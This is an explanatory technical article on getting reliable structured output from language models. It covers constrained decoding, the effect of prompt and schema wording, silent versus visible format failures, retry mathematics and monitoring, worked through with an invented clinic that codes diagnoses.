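Three newer commercial models in Lee and colleagues' study lost nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 59 points lower in mathematics when the engine enforced XML. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field. The older GPT-5 nano handled the same prompt well, so the researchers suspect that the newer model's training for structured output covered only JSON.

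### What providers and open-source servers offer

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes an older JSON mode and the newer Structured Outputs. JSON mode ensures only valid JSON, so it would accept the clinic's output with the "diagnosis" key. Structured Outputs also enforces the schema. OpenAI lists its Fine-tuning API among the interfaces that support both features. This is the clearest provider statement here on fine-tuned models.

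According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, constrained decoding ensures that replies comply with a developer's schema, but only some parts of JSON Schema are supported. Customers can also get schema-constrained output from Anthropic's models through Google Cloud (*Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*) and AWS (*Structured output*). On AWS, requesting both structured output and citations returns an error.

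A company that runs its own model has more options, including llama.cpp's grammar module and XGrammar, which the open-source server vLLM can run. These tools act on probabilities that the model has already computed, so they work equally well with fine-tuned weights or a LoRA adapter, provided they use that model's tokens. If the model is fine-tuned to write a block of reasoning before its answer, enforcing the format from the first token would prevent the reasoning, so enforcement should begin only after that block ends.

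### Does enforcement remove the wording effect?

Enforcing the format removes the part of a wording effect that consists of malformed output. To see how enforcement affects the rest, the tester reruns every wording on the same inputs with enforcement on, then compares the share of correct answers with the P(C) obtained by lenient extraction without enforcement.

With wording B from the scoring example, the model broke the format in 60% of cases but got 80% of the diagnoses right. The last two columns show two possible results of the rerun, both invented.

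| Wording B, 1,000 cases | No enforcement | Enforced, answers unchanged | Enforced, answers worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis filed | 320 | 800 | 650 |
| Wrong diagnosis filed | 80 | 200 | 350 |
| Nothing filed | 600 | 0 | 0 |

If wording A stays at 800 under enforcement, the wording effect disappears in the middle column. In the last column, 15 points of it remain, and no parser will detect them. Even in the good case, the number of wrong diagnoses in the clinic's files rises from 80 to 200, because the parser used to reject 120 outputs that were both invalid and wrong.

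The closest published test is in the October paper by Nguyen and colleagues, who report each score with its standard deviation across prompts. The results below are a selection from their tests of free reasoning followed by JSON, over nine prompts. In these tests, enforcement also restricts the answer to a whole number, or to exactly four letters.

| General model and task | No enforcement | Enforcement |
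|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, GSM8K | 47.1% ± 28.4 | 74.9% ± 2.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 68.8% ± 8.5 | 75.8% ± 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, last letters | 72.0% ± 4.9 | 76.4% ± 5.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B, last letters | 53.6% ± 3.5 | 63.4% ± 5.2 |

With the format enforced, the spread between prompts shrank for all nine models on GSM8K, but for only four of ten on the letters task. Enforcement seems to remove the spread that comes from unparseable output, but not the spread that comes from the answers themselves.

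Silent failures also rose for Qwen3.5-2B. Without enforcement, 63.1% of its GSM8K outputs parsed and 47.1% were correct, so about 16% were validly formatted but wrong. Enforcement raised that share to about 25%. It is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does no more harm than a missing one, which may not be true in a clinic.

This only partly tests rewording, because the nine prompts vary the task description and the layout of the reasoning but all use the same sentence to ask for JSON. Nguyen and colleagues also don't report lenient scores without enforcement, so we don't know how many right answers turned into wrong ones. Tam and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o mini are similarly mixed. Compared with only asking for the format, schema enforcement cut the standard deviation across prompts from 4.4 to 0.7 points on GSM8K but raised it from 3.7 to 6.9 on a task about shuffled objects.

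Enforcing a schema makes the model write the schema's key names, and their wording can affect accuracy. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, kept enforcement on throughout and renamed one key from "steps" to a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. With no other change, GSM8K accuracy rose from 81.3% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 60.5% to 48.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

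In that condition the prompt still showed the old key, so the prompt and the schema disagreed. When both changed together, Llama-3.2-3B improved to 68.5%, and the effects over seven models ranged from −2 to +14 points. The long key adds an instruction, so this isn't pure rewording. But it shows that a model is still sensitive to text when the format is enforced, and that a developer who edits a schema should edit the prompt to match. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar loss. Accuracy on film reviews fell by 6 to 9 points when the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative" and the engine allowed only synonyms.

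In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) tested models on questions with several equally good answers. When asked to name a colour, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in ordinary chat but always did in JSON. Enforcing the schema made almost no further difference to the variety of answers, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that requesting a format matters more than enforcing it in the decoder.

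For specialised models the evidence is thinner. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, fine-tuned two models of under a billion parameters to turn spoken pizza orders into data, using six notations for the same content. They did not enforce the format, but they counted silent errors separately. These are the results for Qwen3.5-0.8B on 1,357 orders written by people:

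| Notation | Correct | Silent error | Unparseable | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 81.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Plain words, such as "pizza 1 extra cheese" | 87.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Enforcement could improve the JSON version by at most 0.3 points, because the model had already learned the format from fine-tuning. Switching to the plain-word notation helped far more. Even if enforcement turned every unparseable plain-word output into a silent error, silent errors would total 9.1%, still well below the figure for JSON. Part of the difference came from orders with negation, such as "no onions", which the plain-word notation expresses the way customers do.

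A schema needs to leave room for refusals. Ahmed and colleagues trained the models to return a special string for anything that wasn't purely an order, and without such training a model turns "hehe hehe" into a pizza order. An engine that permits only valid orders would block that string and force the model to invent an order. The clinic's schema likewise needs a permitted value for "no diagnosis possible".

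None of these studies tests a specialised model and its initial model on the same reworded format instructions, with and without enforcement. The comparison by Jeong and colleagues comes closest. Restricting the output to option letters more than halved the medical models' losses, but each model had only one prompt. BioMistral is a good candidate for the full test because almost all its medicine lists in Pator's study were unparseable. Enforcement would make the complete lists valid, and comparing them with the reference lists would show how many named the right medicines.

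## Deciding whether a model is fit for a structured pipeline

A model that violates the required output format in 2% of cases may be fine for one system and dangerous in another, depending on what the receiving software does with those outputs and how serious the resulting errors are. Most of the field evidence comes from general models, but a program handles an invalid output the same way whichever model produced it.

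### Where a failed output ends up

Suppose the clinic's program reads a patient's allergies from the key "allergies", and the model writes "known_allergies" instead. What happens next depends on a few lines of code that a developer may have written without much thought:

| What the program does | Result |
|---|---|
| Stops with an error | someone looks at the note |
| Logs the error and goes on to the next note | the patient is missing from the table |
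| Fills in a default value, "none" | the file shows no allergies |
| Takes the first text value it finds | the patient's medicines appear as allergies |

In the last two rows, the program has turned a visible failure into a silent one.

*Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a searchable store of documents, and found incompatible output formats in 26 of them. The finance module of h2oGPT, a document tool, expected JSON, but the model sometimes used another notation, so decoding failed. At other times the JSON parsed but lacked a key or had a timestamp in the wrong format, and the software malfunctioned later. Most of these applications ran on GPT models of that time. Newer models produce the wrong format less often, but replacing the model doesn't fix code that mishandles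 a bad output.

Validation caught only one of two similar errors described in *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026). The models converted clinical notes into FHIR, a standard format for health records, using codes from SNOMED, an international list of clinical terms. One output failed validation because it named the code list as "snomed" where the standard requires a full web address. In the other case, the note described type 2 diabetes, but the model used the code for diabetes in general. That code is valid, so the error passed validation and the record lost the type of diabetes.

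The software that receives a model's output can also fail to report a format error. If a model calls an online service with a value outside the permitted list, the service may return an empty result instead of an error. In *SilentProbe*, Li and Guo (2026) sent deliberately altered requests to live services from 27 vendors. When the service's machine-readable schema contained the rule that the request broke, all 111 requests produced an explicit error. When only the written documentation contained it, 44 of 61 failed silently. Models that used these services detected the silent failure 12% of the time and never repaired it, and in 41% of cases they wrongly told the user there was nothing to find. Adding the permitted values to the schema cut the failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89.

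### Dropped records and biased results

Dropping unreadable outputs is common even in research. The pipeline in *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal witnesses, logged each malformed output from its model judge and moved to the next item without retrying. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), about 18,000 of 193,000 outputs stayed unlabelled because the models that checked them failed.

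Dropping notes for which the model's output breaks the format does little harm if the failures are random, but they often aren't. Suppose a clinic wants to know how many patients get an infection after surgery. It has 900 short notes, of which 5% record an infection, and 100 long notes, of which 40% do. The true rate is 85 in 1,000, or 8.5%. The model breaks the format on 1% of the short notes and 60% of the long ones. Dropping those 69 notes, about 7% of the total, leaves about 61 infections in 931 notes, or 6.5%, which underestimates the true rate by almost a quarter.

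*HUGO-CS* (2026) describes using OpenAI's o4-mini to collect experimental results on cold spraying, a method of coating metal, from research articles. The model's readable outputs covered 1,074 articles and 3,366 experiments, or 3.1 per article. Another 37 outputs were unreadable, often because they were very long, so the researchers went through those articles by hand and found 261 experiments in 33 of them, or 7.9 per article. Dropping the unreadable outputs would have lost 3% of the relevant articles but 7% of the experiments. People may also find more experiments than a model does, but that probably explains little of the gap, because the researchers found only four experiments per article when they hand-labelled 20 random articles that had passed every check.

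Length isn't always a good guide to which inputs will fail. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, outputs that failed to parse tended to come from longer clinical notes, but the correlation was weak (−0.08). Hospital discharge summaries were the longest notes, but their outputs parsed more often than those from other notes of equal length, probably because the summaries follow a template. Physicians' notes, which contain dense strings of laboratory values that a model has to quote correctly, did worst. The clinic should compare its missing notes with the rest by type and department as well as by length.

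Dropping unreadable outputs can also distort a comparison of models. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-sorting benchmark, Mistral 7B gave unreadable replies for 2,771 of 38,377 documents, and gpt-oss-20b did so for 9. Leaving these out raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points.

It is better to report missing records and calculate how much they could change the result than to drop them. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) resamples an unreadable reply once, records it as missing if it fails again, and then recomputes the result with the least favourable values in place of the missing ones. *AMEL* (2026) applies a similar check to 5,965 unreadable replies, whose share differed between experimental conditions. For the clinic, this gives a wide range that contains the true infection rate, from 6.1% if none of the 69 missing patients had an infection to 13.0% if all of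 them did.

### Several steps and repeated attempts

If a pipeline has three steps that each succeed 95% of the time and fail independently, all three succeed in about 86% of cases (0.95³). If the same input notes cause failures at every step, the overall success rate can be as high as 95%.

Failures on the rules within one contract also compound. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models prompts with up to 12 rules, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. With eight rules, the models followed about 41% of the individual rules but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. Vasileva finds that a model's failures on different rules are nearly independent. But raising the 41% average to the eighth power gives 0.08%, about 70 times too low, because the average combines strong and weak models, and easy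 and hard rules. Strong models on easy rules account for most of the full successes.

For retries, calculating from the average errs in the more dangerous direction. Take the clinic's notes again, where 90% of inputs fail 1% of the time and 10% fail 60% of the time. The average failure rate is 6.9%. If every retry is a fresh random draw, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Inputs still failing | Prediction from the average |
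|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 0.002% |

After the first attempt, 87% of the remaining inputs are hard ones, and each still has a 60% chance of failing again. Getting below 0.1% would take ten attempts. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give the general formula. If input i passes with probability pᵢ, then

share still failing after k attempts = average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

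A developer can estimate this directly by running each test input several times. Meir and colleagues also prove that the best strategy on a fixed budget is to try every input once and send the failures to the back of the queue. This suits an overnight batch because a few impossible notes can't use up the whole budget, though it doesn't make those notes any easier to process.

Published results show the same shortfall. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, cites a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt. Independent retries would have raised this to 98.6% within three attempts, but the agent reached only 81.2%. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts staying in the model's context and misleading it. The evidence for this is thin, because Yang estimated the size of the effect from the same 81.2% it is meant to explain. Another agent, which started afresh each time,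 solved 49.5% of its tasks within five attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent. Differences in task difficulty could explain both gaps. A retry that includes the validator's error message but leaves out the failed output is still worth testing.

Under greedy decoding, repeating an identical prompt doesn't help, because the model writes the same output again. Commey notes that hardware and batching can slightly change outputs even at a temperature of zero, which might occasionally reverse a near-tie, but a retry policy can't rely on this. A retry has to change something, for instance by adding the error message, using another tested wording, or sampling.

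Retries also do nothing about silent failures, because a validator asks for another attempt only when it finds an error. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) expresses this as a bound for each step:

probability that the step fails ≤ ρᴿ + α

ρ is the highest chance that an attempt is rejected, R is the number of attempts, and α is the highest chance that the loop accepts a wrong output. With ρ at 10% and four attempts, the first term is 0.01%. Retrying doesn't lower α, so an α of 2% stays at 2%, and over three steps the wrong acceptances can add up to 6%. In practice α may be much larger. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, models that followed the schema more than 97% of the time still got 17% to 31% of the individual values wrong.

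### Two limits and a choice of remedies

Visible and silent failures need separate limits because their costs differ. A visible failure usually costs the time someone spends handling the case. A silent failure costs whatever the wrong value causes before anyone notices it, which is harder to estimate, but even a rough figure helps. The company then sets a maximum rate for each kind and compares it with the upper confidence bound from the test, not with the measured rate. If either bound is above its limit, the company has several remedies to choose from:

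| Remedy | When it fits | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed template | a program writes every prompt | later edits to the template |
| A step that puts users' requests into the template | people word their own requests | whether it loses part of a request |
| Constrained decoding | the form is wrong but the answers are right | errors among the newly valid outputs |
| Retry with a changed prompt | failures vary from run to run | the inputs that never pass |
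| A second model that only formats | the answer is there, in prose | whether it alters or invents answers |
| Human review | failures are few and errors costly | whether reviewers really read the input |
| Another model | the other remedies fall short | everything, with a full new test |

*MedVision* (2025), a benchmark of measurements on medical images, shows how to limit the risk of using a second model to extract answers. The first parser accepted only answers inside set markers, and on one task it extracted answers from 79.0% of the replies. The researchers then had another model look for the stated answer in the rejected replies, which raised the share to 93.9%. They left the values from the first parser unchanged, so the second model could not introduce errors into them.

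Renaming misspelt keys takes even less work. *HUGO-CS* matched unexpected keys to missing ones by similar spelling, so "Laser_PWR_Value" became "Laser_Power_Value". This repaired 78 experiments, and a manual check found no wrong matches above the similarity threshold. It wouldn't fix the clinic's "diagnosis", which is spelt nothing like "answer", so the clinic would need an explicit list of accepted names.

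Changing the model may make most of these repairs unnecessary. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), models classified 250 security findings with a single prompt each. GPT-5.6 needed no schema repairs, Claude Sonnet 5 needed one and GLM-5.2 needed seven. Two of Sonnet 5's outputs stayed invalid; the other models had none. A model with no failures in 250 outputs could still have a failure rate of 1.2%, and these figures don't cover wrong classifications.

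### A worked case: coding clinical notes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clinic's specialised model assigns a diagnosis code to each of 200 notes a day, using one fixed template. If an output breaks the contract (a visible failure), a human coder handles the note at a cost of €4. A wrong code that reaches the files (a silent failure) costs €120 on average in rejected bills and corrections. The coders have time for ten extra notes a day, so the limit for visible failures is 5%. The limit for silent failures is 3%, because the insurer audits any clinic above that.

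The clinic tests the model on 1,000 recent notes. The output breaks the contract in 100 cases. Two coders read the other 900 and find 18 wrong codes. The upper bound for silent failures is 2.7%, which is acceptable, but the bound for visible failures is about 12%.

Of the 100 failures, 70 have the key "diagnosis_code" instead of "code". The other 30 contain codes that don't exist, mostly for long and unusual notes. If the program accepts both key names, the first 70 become usable, though one has a wrong code. If the clinic also constrains decoding to the list of real codes, the other 30 become valid, but six of them are wrong.

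| Version | Notes coded by hand | Wrong codes filed | Upper bound, silent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100 | 18 | 2.7% | €2,560 |
| Both key names accepted | 30 | 19 | 2.8% | €2,400 |
| Codes enforced as well | 0 | 25 | 3.5% | €3,000 |

Only the second version meets both limits, with an upper bound of about 4% for visible failures. Enforcement would give perfect format compliance, but it exceeds the limit on silent failures. It also costs more, because sending a note to a coder is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong code is above 4/120, or 3.3%, and for these 30 notes the chance is 20%. The clinic should confirm the result on new notes, because it designed the repair after seeing these failures.

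Real medical coding projects report the same two kinds of error. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), which covers billing codes for doctors' notes, reports that many models added code fences or comments even though the prompt included a schema. The structured-output feature of Ollama, a program for running models locally, mostly fixed this. The paper lists invented diagnosis codes as a separate kind of error. A schema can block those only if it contains the full code list, but a simple lookup after generation would also catch them.

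*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete pipeline of this kind on a much larger scale, which converted 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables. Fixed rules handle the simple sections and general Gemini models the complex ones. For sections in between, the rules run first, and a model takes over only if their output fails a check. A schema constrains the models' output, validators check it, and any violation triggers a retry. The conversion cost about €1,895, or 0.6 cents per summary.

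Every record in Schwethelm and colleagues' final tables fits the schema, so checking against the schema cannot detect the errors that remain. Three doctors compared samples with the original text and found that accuracy ranged from 92.2% for test results to 99.8% for allergies. An error rate of 8% may be tolerable in research on thousands of patients, but not when treating one patient. The researchers also found that using code to correct predictable faults, such as malformed dates, worked better than adding very specific rules to the prompt, because the extra rules made the models overthink simple cases. They did not compare their models with specialised medical ones.

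### When a brittle model is the better choice

If a program writes every prompt from one tested template, sensitivity to other wordings doesn't matter. Suppose a specialised model gets 90% of answers right and keeps the format 99% of the time with its template, but only 60% with other wordings. A general model gets 82% of answers right and keeps the format 97% of the time with any wording. If format and content errors are independent, the specialised model gets both right 89% of the time with the template and 54% with other wordings, compared with 80% for the general model with any wording. The specialised model is the better choice overall as long as fewer than about 27% of requests depart from the template.

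A well-chosen prompt can bring even a weak model close to full compliance. In the clinical-notes study, Llama-3.1-8B returned parseable JSON for 59.8% of notes when asked for any medical information and 97.8% when asked for one category, such as medications. The second request is easier, so the gain doesn't come from wording alone. Commey tested a system prompt that stressed the output contract, which raised Qwen 2.5 7B's passes on strict extraction from 4 to 30 out of 30 but lowered its passes on cited answers from 26 to 16.

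A clinic that needs only answers to exam-style questions has no reason to reject BioMistral for failing to produce JSON lists of medicines. This reasoning fails if the prompt template can change, such as when staff can add a sentence to it or a server update alters the chat template around it.

### Keeping the system within its limits

A test result applies to one combination of prompt, model, adapter, schema and server software. The clinic should therefore keep a *regression set*, a fixed collection of inputs and wordings that it reruns whenever any of these changes. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run every time. A set of this size catches a sharp rise in failures, such as when a new template produces code fences, but it is too small to detect gradual drift. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 3%, the expected number of failures in 200 cases goes from two to six, a difference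 that could easily be chance.

Drift shows up in production, where the clinic handles 200 notes a day, or 6,000 a month. For each note, the log should keep the exact prompt, the raw output, the stop reason, every validator error, any repair, and the versions of the model and adapter. These logs contain patient data and need the same protection as the notes. Specifying the exact model version in the code also helps. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists a missing version number and a lack of structured output among nine poor practices. The paper's detection tool found at least one of them in 73.5% of 692 open-source projects.

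An alarm on the overall failure rate can miss a serious change. Suppose 3% of the clinic's outputs fail, nearly all because the explanation is too long. After an update, 3% still fail, but now nearly all because the "code" key is missing. The alarm should therefore also respond to changes in the mix of failure types. It should track first attempts separately from final results, because in Verma's study every first attempt by Haiku failed, but retries eventually fixed most of its outputs.

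Silent failures need their own checks. A sudden rise in default values, in "no diagnosis possible" or in one particular code is a reason to read some of the notes. In *HUGO-CS*, a person reviewed statistically unusual values and sometimes found them correct. One sample of pure aluminium had stretched by 60.3% before breaking, compared with an average of 4.7% for its class, and the figure matched the source article. These checks miss wrong values that look ordinary, so the clinic also needs someone to compare a random sample of valid outputs with the original notes every month.
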